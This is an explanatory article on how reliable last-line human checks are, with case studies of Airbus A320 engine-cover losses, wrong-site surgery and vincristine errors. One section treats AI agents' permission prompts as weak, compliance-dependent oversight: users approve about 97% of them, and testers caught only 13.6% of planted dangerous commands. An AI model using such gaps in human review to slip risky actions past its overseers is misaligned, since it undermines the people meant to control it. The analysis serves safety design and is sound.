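# Are human last-line checks reliable when they depend on the operator doing them?

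## What is a last-line check, and when does it depend on compliance?

A last-line check is a person's final chance to stop an error before it causes harm. A surgical team makes one when it pauses before the first incision, and a programmer makes one when deciding whether to let an AI system run a command. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment and procedures, want to know how often such checks fail and why. The answer matters more as organisations automate work and keep a person to approve the result.

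In aircraft maintenance, for example, a technician who services an airliner's engine opens the large hinged covers around it, called fan cowl doors, and afterwards has to close and latch them. Before departure, a pilot walks round the aircraft and checks the latches, among many other things. Fastening the latches is the *final task*, the last physical or procedural step that makes the system safe. The pilot's inspection is the last-line check, which confirms that the final task was done.

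The technician's job and the pilot's check concern the same latch but fail differently. If the technician forgets the latch, the aircraft is unsafe, and a careful look would reveal it. If the technician does the job properly but the pilot forgets to look, nothing happens, and nobody learns that the check was missed. A last-line check can therefore lapse for a long time without anyone noticing.

An airliner can taxi and take off with its engine covers unlatched, as one did from London Heathrow in May 2013, losing the covers of both engines. In *Airbus A319-131, G-EUOE*, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch called the pilots' walk-round "not entirely effective" at detecting unlatched covers and judged a design solution necessary. Closing the latches and checking them are both *compliance-dependent safeguards*, meaning they protect only if a person carries out a step that nothing physically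 forces.

### Defences in layers

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) described the model of accidents that most safety professionals now use. He observed that high-technology systems have many defensive layers. Some are engineered, such as alarms, physical barriers and automatic shutdowns. Others rely on people, such as surgeons, pilots and control room operators, and others on procedures and administrative controls. He compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

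Reason traced the holes to two sources. *Active failures* are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually short-lived. *Latent conditions* come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers, and they may lie dormant for years. Some create the circumstances in which people err, such as time pressure or understaffing. Others weaken a defence directly, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. Forgetting a latch is an active failure by the technician, while latent conditions would include a latch that looks shut when it is open and a rota that leaves one technician with too many aircraft at the end of a night.

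A last-line check is the final layer of protection, so no later check can catch what it misses. The only errors that reach it are those every earlier layer missed. If the earlier layers work well, these errors are rare, and the person doing the check spends nearly all of their time looking at things that are in order.

How much protection the last slice adds depends on whether its holes open independently of those in the other slices. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a later paper on the metaphor, describes holes that open and close at random and lead to harm when they happen to align. But Reason himself wrote that mishaps are far from random and fall into recurrent patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people.

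As an invented example, suppose technicians leave a latch open on one flight in 1,000, and pilots miss one in ten latches that are opened deliberately to test them. If the two failures are independent, an aircraft departs with an open latch once in 10,000 flights. But suppose the latches technicians really leave open are mostly in poor light or look shut, and pilots miss half of the latches left open. The rate is then one in 2,000 flights. If pilots miss all of them, it is one in 1,000, the same as with no pilot check.

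This is called *dependence*, the extent to which one check's failure makes another check's failure more likely. Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants have long had to quantify it. An established method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), sorts dependence into five levels. Yang and Park list them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* as zero, low, moderate, high and complete. Each level has its own equation for the probability that a second action fails given what happened in the first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since developed a model based instead on how the failure of a first human action changes the context in which people take the later ones.

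A person's check can also depend on the machine being checked. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. If a reviewer judges a command by the system's own description of it and that description is wrong, the review is likely to be wrong too.

### Where compliance enters

Layers differ in kind as well as in number, and safety engineers rank them. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, lists five levels in order of preference:

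1. elimination, which removes the hazard at its source;
2. substitution, which swaps it for something safer;
3. engineering controls, which keep the hazard away from people;
4. administrative controls, such as training, job rotation and work rules;
5. personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators.

NIOSH ranks the levels in this order because the upper three work "without significant human interaction", while the lower two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. For example, a respirator protects only a worker who wears it correctly every time.

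The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, divides the middle of the list more finely. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then alter the design to make a mishap rarer or milder, then add engineered features that interrupt the mishap. Warning devices come next, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. Designers should avoid relying on the last group alone for hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone. The standard also reserves a probability level, "Eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist, and a hazard cannot be moved into that level through training, warnings or cautions.

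For the engine cover, the ranking might start with an engine that technicians could service without opening a cover, which would eliminate the problem. Next would be a cover that stayed on in flight with a latch open, which would make the error harmless. An *interlock*, a design feature that prevents the next step until the safe condition is met, would rank lower. The engine would not start while a latch was open, just as a microwave oven will not run with its door ajar. A warning light in the cockpit would rank below the interlock, followed by a rule that the pilot must look.

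The most important distinction for last-line checks is between an interlock and a warning light. A simple test is what happens if the person does nothing. A working interlock keeps the engine off, but with a light or a rule the aircraft leaves anyway. Checks that let the aircraft leave are compliance-dependent, including the warning light, which helps only if the crew notices it and acts on it.

Hospitals use a similar ranking when they decide how to respond to an accident. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) sorts actions into stronger, intermediate and weaker according to how far they rely on people remembering to do the task correctly. Using tubing that physically cannot connect to the wrong device is a stronger action. Warnings, new policies and training are weaker actions, often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone. Having two nurses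 independently calculate a high-risk dose is an intermediate action, while having one person review another's calculation is a weaker one. This fits what dependence between the two checks would predict, since a reviewer who starts from someone else's answer is more likely to repeat an error in it.

These rankings are judgements about types of measure and give no failure rate for each level. They also disagree in places. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement puts checklists in its intermediate group, whereas *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan et al., 2025) describes a hierarchy that places them with reminders and double checks, among the less effective, people-focused changes. A well-run checklist may work better than a badly designed interlock. NIOSH says a good engineering control should need little action from the user,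 should not make the work harder, and should prevent users from interfering with it.

A person can fail to comply in two ways. An *omission* is a required step left out unintentionally, like the forgotten latch. A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a procedure. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says violations are usually well-meaning and rarely malicious, and that most come from a wish to get the job done efficiently. An interlock guards against omissions by blocking the next step until the missed one is done, but it guards against violations only as long as nobody props it open, tapes it down or switches it off.

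Permission prompts in AI agents look like interlocks but are only partly so. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or changing files, rather than only producing text. A *permission prompt* is a request that the agent's user approve or refuse one proposed action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the basic arrangement in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. The agent cannot proceed without an answer, but the user can approve the action with a click, without reading the command, understanding it or judging it safe. The prompt therefore forces the user to answer, but the check itself still depends on compliance. A maintenance form that the software will not close without a signature has the same weakness.

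### Approving and catching

The *approval rate* is the share of all requests, safe or not, that a reviewer approves. The *catch rate* is the share of the real errors reaching a check that the check stops. The approval rate is easy to measure by counting the reviewer's clicks, but it isn't enough to determine the catch rate, and the two can differ by as much as 100 percentage points.

Consider four imaginary reviewers, each of whom receives 1,000 requests, approves 970 and refuses 30. All four have an approval rate of 97%.

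| Reviewer | Dangerous requests | Dangerous ones refused | Safe ones refused | Dangerous ones approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 28 | 0 | 100% |
| C | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 | about 3% |
| D | 300 | 30 | 0 | 270 | 10% |

Reviewer A makes no mistakes, while Reviewer C does about as well as someone who refuses 3% of requests at random without reading them. A manager who saw only their approval rates could not tell them apart.

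Two further quantities explain the differences. The *base rate* is how often the thing being looked for is present: 3% of requests for A and C, 0.2% for B, 30% for D. A *false alarm* is the refusal of a request that was safe. Write $b$ for the base rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate $A$ is then

$$A = 1 - [\,bc + (1-b)f\,].$$

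That equation has three unknowns on its right-hand side, so knowing $A$ can put an upper limit on the catch rate but does not determine it. Since $f$ cannot be negative, $c$ can be at most $(1-A)/b$. If 97% of requests are approved and 30% are dangerous, no reviewer can catch more than a tenth of the dangerous ones, because only 3% of all requests are refused. If 3% or fewer are dangerous at the same approval rate, the catch rate can be anywhere from zero to 100%.

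Reviewer B stops both dangerous requests, but because such requests are rare, 28 of B's 30 refusals (93%) are false alarms. The people whose work B holds up may see B as an obstacle. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what the two dangerous requests would have done.

To calculate the catch rate, someone has to know which requests were dangerous, which a log of decisions doesn't record. They can plant dangerous requests or have a sample examined independently afterwards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports both an approval rate and a catch rate. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, most of them probably routine, while paid testers in a separate company experiment caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

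### What "reliable" means

A last-line check is reliable if its catch rate is high enough for the harm at stake and stays that high over time, under ordinary working conditions.

The first part means that no single catch rate is adequate for every check. If 1,000 errors a year reach a reviewer who catches 95% of them, 50 get through. Most organisations would accept that if each error took an hour to fix, but it would be a disaster if each could kill a patient. The number of errors arriving matters as much as the reviewer's skill, so a check can become inadequate with no change in the reviewer, because an upstream layer has weakened or the volume of work has grown.

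Under the second part, a check can't be judged by its first week. People respond less to signals that they see often and that never lead to anything, which psychologists call *habituation*. The catch rate in an opening trial may therefore be a poor predictor of the same staff's catch rate a year later.

Ordinary conditions include night shifts, interruptions, deadlines and the two-hundredth request of the day. HSE warns companies not to assume that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and act on it immediately, or that people will always follow procedures. It says risk assessments also commonly err by giving a precise, usually very low probability of human failure without recording the data or assumptions behind it. Anyone relying on a catch rate likewise needs a record of who did the checking, what they were looking for, how many harmless cases they had already seen, and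 whether they knew they were being tested.

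## What happened when Airbus A320 engine covers kept coming off?

Airliners of the Airbus A320 family (the A318, A319, A320 and A321) have been losing engine covers in flight since 1992. In the fullest account, *Report on the accident to Airbus A319-131, G-EUOE London Heathrow Airport* (2015), Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) counted 38 losses, and Airbus gathered details of 32 of them. In every case, someone had opened the covers on the ground and not fastened them properly before the aircraft left. The aircraft, the error and the final check stayed much the same for two decades while engineers kept changing the safeguards, so we can see fairly clearly what each kind of change achieved.

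### How an open door can look shut

The fan cowl doors are two curved panels that wrap around the front part of the engine. Each is about 1.4 metres long and 3.1 metres around the curve, and weighs more than 40 kilograms. They hang from hinges at the top and meet underneath the engine, where latches on one door hook onto the other. The V2500, one of the two engine types on the older A320s, has four latches.

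The engine sits so close to the ground that technicians usually have to lie down to fasten the latches on its cover doors. A person standing beside the engine can hardly see the latches. Once lowered, the doors hang almost shut under their own weight, even if nobody has fastened a latch.

By 2013, V2500 aircraft had two features meant to make an unlatched door easy to see. A spring-loaded bar, the hold-open device, kept lowered doors sticking out about 25 mm from the casing in front. The latch handles were also meant to hang about 95 mm below the door when open. But many technicians clipped the loose hook back into the handle because they thought a low-hanging latch might injure someone. The handles then hung only 40 to 60 mm below the door. The maintenance manual forbade this, but half the airlines that Airbus surveyed said they did it.

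### The accident at Heathrow

On the night of 23 May 2013, two British Airways technicians had six aircraft to service at Heathrow. Two of these, an A319 registered G-EUOE and an A321 registered G-EUXI, needed a weekly check. The check included reading the oil level in a generator on each engine, which required opening the fan cowl doors.

Both of G-EUOE's generators were low on oil. The technicians had not brought oil or the special hand pump because top-ups were rarely needed. When the airline later sampled 500 generator oil readings, only 15 had led to a top-up. The technicians lowered the doors on to the hold-open devices, left them unlatched and went on to other aircraft, meaning to come back. Under the manual, they should have left the doors either propped fully open or latched, and put warning notices in the cockpit. They did neither. One colleague told the AAIB that about 70% of the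 technicians he worked with would have left the doors the same way.

About three hours later they drove back in separate vans, passed the aircraft they had been working on, G-EUOE, on stand 513, and stopped by mistake at G-EUXI on stand 517. Neither man checked the registration. They found the doors latched, thought this strange, and decided that somebody else must have closed them. They also found plenty of oil, and decided that it had drained back into the generators as the engines cooled. They properly latched the doors again and checked each other's latches, as company procedure required.

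All five maintenance staff the AAIB interviewed knew of earlier mix-ups like this. Technicians had usually noticed the mistake when they went to sign the technical log, the maintenance record kept on board. That night, under a local rule for weekly checks, staff had already taken G-EUXI's log to an office. The two technicians signed off G-EUOE in a crew room instead. They told colleagues there about the closed doors and the risen oil level, and nobody suggested they had been to the wrong aircraft.

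Both men were on overtime, and one had worked 12 shifts in 14 days, though their hours complied with the airline's rules. A human-factors specialist estimated from those hours that each had about a two-in-five chance of being very sleepy. He put the risk of an incident at about twice that of the normal shift pattern for one man and two-thirds higher for the other. These estimates come from attendance records, so they can show that tiredness was likely but not that it caused the wrong turn.

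In the morning the co-pilot walked around the aircraft and saw nothing unusual. He was not rushed and nothing blocked his view. He worked from memory, as pilots at many airlines do. He had watched an 18-minute training video some years before, but the airline had never tested him on the inspection. He did not know that an unlatched door leaves a gap, and he checked the latches by leaning over. He later said he would have had to get down on his hands and knees to see them clearly.

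The driver of the tug that pushed the aircraft back also inspected it. He had been trained to check that the "engine clips" were closed, but the training included no picture of one. The AAIB concluded that he could not realistically have been expected to find the fault.

Another employee happened to be photographing the aircraft for a training film. The photographs show the gap on the right engine and two latches hanging below the left one. The latches were hard to see because most of the bright paint on their handles was missing or covered by blue overspray. The investigators thought the gap was obvious to anyone who had been told about it but easy to miss otherwise.

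The doors of both engines tore off as the aircraft lifted from the runway. A piece of one door punctured a fuel pipe on the right engine, which then leaked about 127 kg of fuel a minute. The crew turned back. Twenty-three minutes after take-off, during the approach, the fuel caught fire. The pilots shut the engine down and landed while it was still burning, and all 80 people on board escaped down the slides on the other side without serious injury. No earlier door loss in the series had damaged an engine's fuel system. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had not thought of lost doors as potentially catastrophic, though nobody had formally assessed the risk.

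### Making the latches easier to see

Manufacturers had been working on the problem since 1999. Before the Heathrow accident they had made six main changes to V2500 aircraft.

| Year | Change | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Fluorescent red-orange paint on the latch handles | Someone looking under the engine, and the paint lasting |
| 1999 | Labels on the doors telling staff to latch them | Someone reading the label and acting on it |
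| 1999 | Weighted latches that hang down when open (France made them compulsory in 2000) | Technicians leaving the hooks free, and someone looking low enough |
| 2000 | The hold-open device (compulsory in France from 2001) | Someone knowing what the gap means |
| 2012 | A caution in the manual against walking away from doors that are closed but unlatched | Technicians following the manual |
| 2012 | A "remove before flight" flag for the hold-open device, optional on existing aircraft | A technician attaching it and someone seeing it |

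Several of these are pieces of hardware, but all six are still compliance-dependent.

The AAIB compared the rate of losses before and after the hanging latches and the hold-open device became compulsory. Up to the end of 2002, A320-family aircraft lost doors 12 times in 15.3 million flights, or once every 1.28 million. From 2003 to the end of 2013, they lost doors 25 times in 60.5 million flights, or once every 2.42 million. All 25 aircraft complied with the orders requiring the changes.

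The number of losses doubled from 12 to 25 because the fleet was flying four times as much, but the rate roughly halved. At the old rate there would have been about 47 losses in the second period, so the changes may have prevented about 22. They may also have prevented fewer, because some of the drop in the rate could be chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, 12 or more of the 37 losses would still fall in the earlier period about one time in 18. Airlines and manufacturers were also sending staff bulletins about the problem in those years, which may explain some of the drop.

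None of this shows what share of unlatched doors pilots caught on their walk-round, because nobody knows how many they spotted. British Airways received reports of unlatched doors found before flight, but staff reported the problem too rarely to give a count. The AAIB judged the walk-round unreliable from the failures alone. That is a fair conclusion from 38 losses, but pilots could still have been catching half of the unlatched doors or nearly all of them.

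### Latches on the side facing the fuselage

One pattern in the losses helps show what people were missing. The V2500 engine has its latches on the right-hand door, while the other engine type, the CFM56, has them on the left-hand door. The latches therefore face the fuselage on the left engine of a V2500 aircraft and on the right engine of a CFM56 aircraft.

| Engine type | Left engine lost doors | Right engine lost doors | Both |
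|---|---|---|---|
| V2500 | 17 (latches inboard) | 5 (latches outboard) | 1 |
| CFM56 | 4 (latches outboard) | 10 (latches inboard) | 0 |

Excluding the accident that involved both engines, engines with inboard latches lost doors 27 times and engines with outboard latches 9 times. The side of the aircraft that lost more doors differed between the two engine types, which matters more than the three-to-one ratio. Neither people taking less care on one side of the aircraft nor technicians' habit of opening only the right-hand door to read the oil explains this difference, since either would make the same side do worse with both types.

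The most likely explanation is that inboard latches are harder to see. A person walking around an airliner mostly sees the outer face of each engine, and the inboard latches are on the far side of the curve. They may also be harder for the technician to reach and check. The losses don't show how much each effect contributed, because every loss required both a technician to leave the latches open and an inspector to miss them. Either way, which side of the engine a latch was on made far more difference than carelessness alone would explain.

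### Why the cockpit had no warning

In 2000, after an A320 lost the doors of its left engine on take-off, the AAIB recommended a cockpit warning for unlatched doors. The French civil aviation authority, the DGAC, replied in July 2004 that for aircraft already in service it preferred to alter the latches so that people could easily spot an open door without a special check. It argued that a cockpit warning could create safety problems of its own, such as false alarms that led pilots to abort take-offs.

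False alarms were a problem. In 2006, Airbus switched off an automatic fuel-leak warning on the same family of aircraft because it had gone off several times without cause. When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If a door sensor gave one false alarm in 100,000 flights, pilots would get about 24 for every cover lost at the later rate. But a warning that comes on while the aircraft is still parked only delays the flight, and the crew find out before they reach the runway. The DGAC's alternative also depended on people noticing the latches, and the losses continued.

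Nobody settled the question with numbers, partly because of how regulators had certified the doors. They treated the doors as part of the aircraft's structure. The manufacturer had to show that the doors could bear flight loads, even with one latch or hinge broken, and regulators then assumed the chance of failure was zero. Nobody had to consider a technician leaving every latch unfastened. A passenger door, by contrast, had to have a cockpit indication if it could be a hazard when unlatched. EASA told the AAIB that, because the engine doors counted as structure, it had not estimated how much risk each modification would remove.

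### A key that stays in the latch

In December 2015, Airbus introduced a different fix, a front latch that technicians can open only with a key. The key has a long red flag attached, is kept in the cockpit, and can't be removed from the latch until the latch is closed. An open latch therefore leaves a flag hanging under the engine and an empty key holder in the cockpit, which the pilots can notice without leaving their seats. EASA made the keyed latch compulsory in March 2016 and gave airlines about three years to fit it.

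The technician cannot put the key away until the front latch is shut, so in that respect it is an interlock. But it has no connection to the engine controls, so the pilots can still start up and depart with the flag hanging below the door. It also confirms only that the front latch is shut, because the others need no key. The AAIB had asked for a reliable means of warning, and it rated the key "Partially Adequate" in *Airbus A319-131, G-EUOE London Heathrow Airport 24 May 2013 Accident* (2025), its record of what followed its recommendations.

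In *The Airbus A320 Family Fan Cowl Door Safety Modification*, Kourousis, Chatzi and Giannopoulos (2018) drew on their experience of aircraft maintenance to work through seven scenarios in which ordinary mistakes might make the key ineffective. In the first three, the technician finds the key in its holder but rushes the engine work to close up in time, forgets to return the key, or hands the job over badly to the next shift. In the other four, the key is missing, and the technician wastes time searching or abandons the job. Nearly all of these problems lead to delays and hurried work rather than an open door.

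The exception is a technician who can't find the key and, as colleagues normally do, uses a personal or spare one, which may have no flag. If the technician forgets the latch, the next person to inspect the engine has little more to go on than before the modification. An empty holder won't help much either if everyone already knows the key is lost. Nobody has tested these scenarios on real aircraft or measured how often they happen, so it's unclear how much this weak point matters.

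Kourousis and colleagues recommended that two people sign to confirm that the doors are closed. Air Canada supported this, and United Airlines told EASA that it had lost no doors since it introduced such a rule in 2006. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an airline that made 250,000 A320 flights a year would expect only about one loss in ten years at the average rate. Even if the second signature did nothing, the airline would have a better than one-in-three chance of losing no doors in that time.

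United also opposed the key when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed to require it. *United Airlines Suffers from Fan Cowl ED (Error Dysfunction)*, a commentary by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the rule-making text. According to that text, United attributed every loss solely to human error and wanted the FAA to address that instead of the design. It added that the key would be another loose item to store and maintain, that fetching it would lengthen routine jobs, and that airlines with their own procedures would pay for it without any benefit.

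United was right to tell EASA that the flag, as another visual cue, works only if people are attentive, but the same is true of a check by the second person who signs. The technicians at Heathrow had checked each other's work. An Aruba Airlines A320 lost a door at Miami in 2016 after four people had checked it, by their own later accounts. One mechanic had checked the latches by torchlight and listened for the click, a second had confirmed that they were flush, and a maintenance supervisor and the first officer had both walked around the aircraft the next morning. The FAA rejected United's request, judging that the safety benefits outweighed the inconvenience.

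### Sensors, and fewer reasons to open the doors

Airbus fitted the A320neo, the newer version of the aircraft, with the cockpit warning that the AAIB had asked for in 2000. According to Airbus' *Preventing Fan Cowl Door Loss*, a sensor at each latch detects whether the doors are closed, and the cockpit display shows a caution if they are not. The crew must still respond to the caution, but they no longer depend on someone having looked under the engine.

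Airbus has also given technicians fewer reasons to open the doors. In its survey, 69% of the losses had followed an oil check or top-up on the generator. Airbus doubled the interval between checks on the older engines from 150 to 300 flying hours. Some engines now have a small access door for reading the oil level, and some have a sensor that reports it. If the risk each time someone opens the doors hasn't changed, halving the oil checks alone should prevent about a third of the losses, without requiring anything more of the technician or the pilot.

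For new designs, EASA changed the certification rule itself in March 2018. The new paragraph, CS 25.1193(f), sets three requirements for engine covers:

- They must stay closed in flight even if someone has fastened one latch improperly, or if one latch or hinge has failed.
- Staff must be able to reach the fastenings and close them without great force or dexterity.
- There must be a reliable means of verifying, before each take-off, that the covers are secure.

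The first requirement would not have protected G-EUOE, because every latch was open. The third comes closer to doing so, but it doesn't require manufacturers to fit sensors. EASA reasoned that other approaches had also proved safe enough. The AAIB rated this response "Partially Adequate" as well. Manufacturers may therefore still propose a check that depends on somebody looking, although EASA tells them in its guidance to take human error into account.

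### Bilbao, while the key was on its way

On 25 October 2018, a Vueling A320 lost both doors of its left engine on take-off from Bilbao, Spain. The aircraft had the older flag arrangement instead of the key, and the deadline for fitting the key was still five months away. AeroInside's *Vueling A320 at Bilbao on Oct 25th 2018* (2020) reports that Spain's accident investigators identified three separate ways the crew could have learned that the doors were open.

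Technicians had opened the doors overnight and should have recorded it in the logbook so that the pilots would know to check them. One of the technicians went to the cockpit and made three other entries, but forgot that one. Both admitted that, although they always lay down to fasten the latches after lowering the doors, they had not done so this time, and neither could say why.

The captain's walk-round was another check, but he noticed nothing wrong. The investigators thought it likely that the doors were hanging almost flush, with little or no gap. They added that he would have seen the open latches if he had crouched. Finally, before pushback, ground staff told the pilots that all doors and covers were closed. The investigators inferred that the ground staff had also mistaken the flush doors for closed ones.

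So the three safeguards were formally separate but did not work independently. The missing entry removed the captain's reason to look harder, and the covers' appearance probably deceived both him and the ground staff. The final confirmation may have been worse than none, because it gave the pilots false reassurance.

Nobody was hurt. The crew didn't learn what had happened until they reached Barcelona, although a passenger had told the purser that the engine seemed to be missing a cover. Meanwhile ten more aircraft took off from the runway at Bilbao and seven landed on it without incident before a landing crew reported large pieces of debris beside it. Vueling finished fitting the key to its affected aircraft less than three months later.

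### Has an aircraft with the key lost a door?

In an undated article, Airbus stated that no aircraft with its newer modifications had lost a door. The losses at Miami and Bilbao are consistent with this, since neither aircraft had the key. The article reports 14 losses since July 2012, 12 of them on A320s. It mentions a retrofit campaign launched in August 2018, so it must have been written after that.

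The strength of this claim depends on how many flights the modified aircraft had made, which Airbus doesn't give. If the modifications had no effect and the old rate of one loss in 2.42 million flights still applied, the modified aircraft would have about a 37% chance of making 2.42 million flights without a loss, and about a 5% chance of making 7.3 million. The whole family averaged about 5.5 million flights a year in the decade to 2013, so a fully modified fleet would reach 7.3 million in less than two years. A record without losses would therefore be weak evidence in the early months of the retrofit but strong evidence several years later. Even then, the key alone couldn't be credited, because the modifications came together with logbook entries and a walk-round that now checks each engine from both sides.

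Two events in 2026 might bear on Airbus's claim. On 22 January a Vueling A321 leaving Fuerteventura dropped what AeroInside describes only as a piece of engine cover. On 19 March an American Airlines A319 lost an engine cowling and returned to Miami, according to a one-line FAA notice in AeroInside's *American A319 near Miami on Mar 19th 2026, dropped engine cowling* (2026). The aircraft left on another flight after about three hours on the ground. The causes are unknown, and so is whether either aircraft had the key. The missing parts may not have been fan cowl doors, since an engine has other covers. If investigators find that someone left a keyed latch open on either aircraft, the claim will no longer hold.

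## Do other safeguards show the same pattern, and what ended it?

Four other safeguards, two in hospitals and two in aviation, also kept failing at the last step after people had tried to fix them, so the A320's engine covers may not be an unusual case. For two of these safeguards, engineers or pharmacists eventually changed the equipment to make the error very hard to commit. The other two still depend on a person getting the last step right.

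### Surgery on the wrong part of the body

On 1 July 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, made a standard procedure compulsory before any operation. It is called the Universal Protocol, and Stahel, Mehler and colleagues (2009), in *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"*, describe its three parts:

1. **Verification.** Before the patient reaches the operating room, staff compare the identity bracelet, the consent form and the medical records with what the patient expects.
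2. **Site marking.** A member of the surgical team, ideally the lead surgeon, marks the skin near the planned incision in permanent ink.
3. **Time-out.** Immediately before the operation, the team stops other work and confirms the patient, the procedure and the site.

The time-out is the last-line check, and all three parts are compliance-dependent, since nothing stops a surgeon from cutting an unmarked leg.

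The parts also depend on one another. According to Stahel and colleagues, 20% to 30% of wrong-site and wrong-patient procedures begin before the patient enters hospital, for example with a mislabelled X-ray or a clinic note that names the wrong side. A team that checks the consent form against the note may find that they agree because both contain the same mistake. Marks on the skin can also fail, because some staff read an X as "not this side" and ordinary ink washes off when nurses clean the skin.

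Some evidence on how well the protocol worked comes from incidents that doctors reported to a Colorado insurer. Stahel and another group of colleagues searched 27,370 of these reports, from January 2002 to June 2008, and found 107 procedures on the wrong site and 25 on the wrong patient. In *Wrong-site, wrong-patient surgeries persist* (2011), a news article about the study, Stahel says he had expected the number to fall almost to zero after the protocol came in. Failure to hold a time-out was among the root causes in 72% of cases.

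All 27,370 reports were of something going wrong, so these numbers don't give a failure rate per operation. The period also includes two and a half years before the protocol was compulsory. But the study found failures after teams had held a time-out. In some cases the surgeon assumed that the mark had rubbed off and amputated the wrong limb. Another surgeon told Stahel privately that he had been about to operate on the wrong leg, and none of the nine people who took part in the time-out had raised a concern.

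Kwaan and colleagues (2006), in *Incidence, Patterns, and Prevention of Wrong-Site Surgery*, used a malpractice insurer's files to try to estimate how well the protocol would work if everybody followed it. They found 25 wrong-site operations, excluding those on the spine, and had medical records for 13. They judged that under the best conditions the protocol might have prevented eight of the 13, or 62%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about a third and 86%. The estimate also depends on judging in hindsight what a careful team would have noticed.

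Observers in operating rooms have found that teams often do the time-out incompletely. Pickering and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations in English hospitals, which use a similar pause from the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. Teams attempted the time-out in 87% of operations but communicated all the required information in only 55% of those time-outs, so fewer than half of the operations had one that covered everything. Somebody was missing from the room in 23% of the attempted time-outs. *Surgical site signing and "time out"* (2010), a summary on the US government's patient-safety website, AHRQ PSNet, reports that adherence to site marking and time-outs at two Canadian teaching hospitals stayed below the optimal level over two years.

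Wrong-site surgery has continued. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) gives the number of wrong surgeries that hospitals reported each year, including those on the wrong patient, the wrong procedure and the wrong implant:

| Year | Reported wrong surgeries |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 94 |
| 2021 | 118 |
| 2022 | 89 |
| 2023 | 112 |
| 2024 | 127 |

Hospitals report voluntarily, so the Joint Commission warns against reading a trend into these figures. Later counts may be even harder to compare because the Joint Commission changed its event definitions in January 2026 (Jacobs, 2026). None of the 2024 cases was fatal, but 36% caused severe permanent harm. Missing or incomplete time-outs made up 10% of the contributing factors that reviewers identified. Reviewers listed about 12 factors for each event, so the time-out may have failed in more than 10% of cases.

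A third of the wrong-side procedures in 2024 were nerve blocks or injections for pain. These procedures are short, and many take place outside the operating room. Stahel and colleagues had already complained in 2009 that doctors in non-surgical specialties often did not use the "universal" protocol.

The protocol also helps little once the surgeon is operating inside the body, where nobody can mark the site beforehand. In July 2026 a surgeon at Kyoto University Hospital removed healthy tissue and left the patient's brain tumour in place. Kyoto University Press' *京大病院 脳手術で誤摘出 自発呼吸不能に* (2026) reports that the laboratory tested two samples during the operation and found no tumour in either. The surgeon, who had done about 100 operations of this kind, decided both times that he had sampled the edge of the tumour or the tissue around it. Both results were correct, but they did not prevent the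 mistake because the surgeon interpreted them himself. Two other doctors who were present did not notice it either. For now, the hospital will require several people to confirm the site before a surgeon removes a tumour.

### A cancer drug injected into the spine

Doctors inject vincristine, a cancer drug, into a vein. Many patients who need it also need a different drug injected into the fluid around the spinal cord. If someone injects vincristine there by mistake, the damage can't be reversed, and the patient almost always dies within days or weeks.

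The last step of a spinal injection is to attach a syringe to the needle and press the plunger. For decades, an ordinary syringe fitted both spinal needles and intravenous lines, so the only safeguard against giving the patient the wrong drug was somebody reading the label.

US doctors reported the first case of vincristine being mistakenly injected into the spine in 1968. Drug-labelling standards later required a warning that the drug is fatal if given this way, both on the syringe and on an outer wrapper to be removed only at the moment of injection. A World Health Organization alert, *Vincristine (and other vinca alkaloids) should only be given intravenously*, counted 55 reported errors since 1968 and noted that they continued despite repeated warnings and extensive labelling. In one US case from 2005, the syringe was meant for another patient.

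Having a second person present did not reliably help either. At Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham, England, in January 2001, a junior doctor supervised by a more senior one was about to inject a drug into a teenager's spine. He asked whether the drug was vincristine, and then whether it was meant for the spine. The senior doctor said yes both times, and the patient died. The junior doctor was right to ask, but he relied on the answer of someone who had made the same mistake. The official inquiry, by Brian Toft, blamed a failure of the hospital's whole system and made 48 recommendations, according to AHRQ PSNet's *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre* (2013).

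The measure that worked was having a pharmacist dilute vincristine in a small infusion bag, or minibag, instead of putting it in a syringe. The drug then drips into a vein through a tube. In the ASCO Post's *NCCN launches campaign to eradicate fatal vincristine errors*, Robert Carlson, head of the US cancer-centre network behind the campaign, said that a bag cannot be used for a spinal injection, so universal adoption would end the error. Someone determined might still connect the tube to a spinal needle if the fittings matched, but a doctor who expected a small syringe and found a bag would have to do something very unusual to harm the patient.

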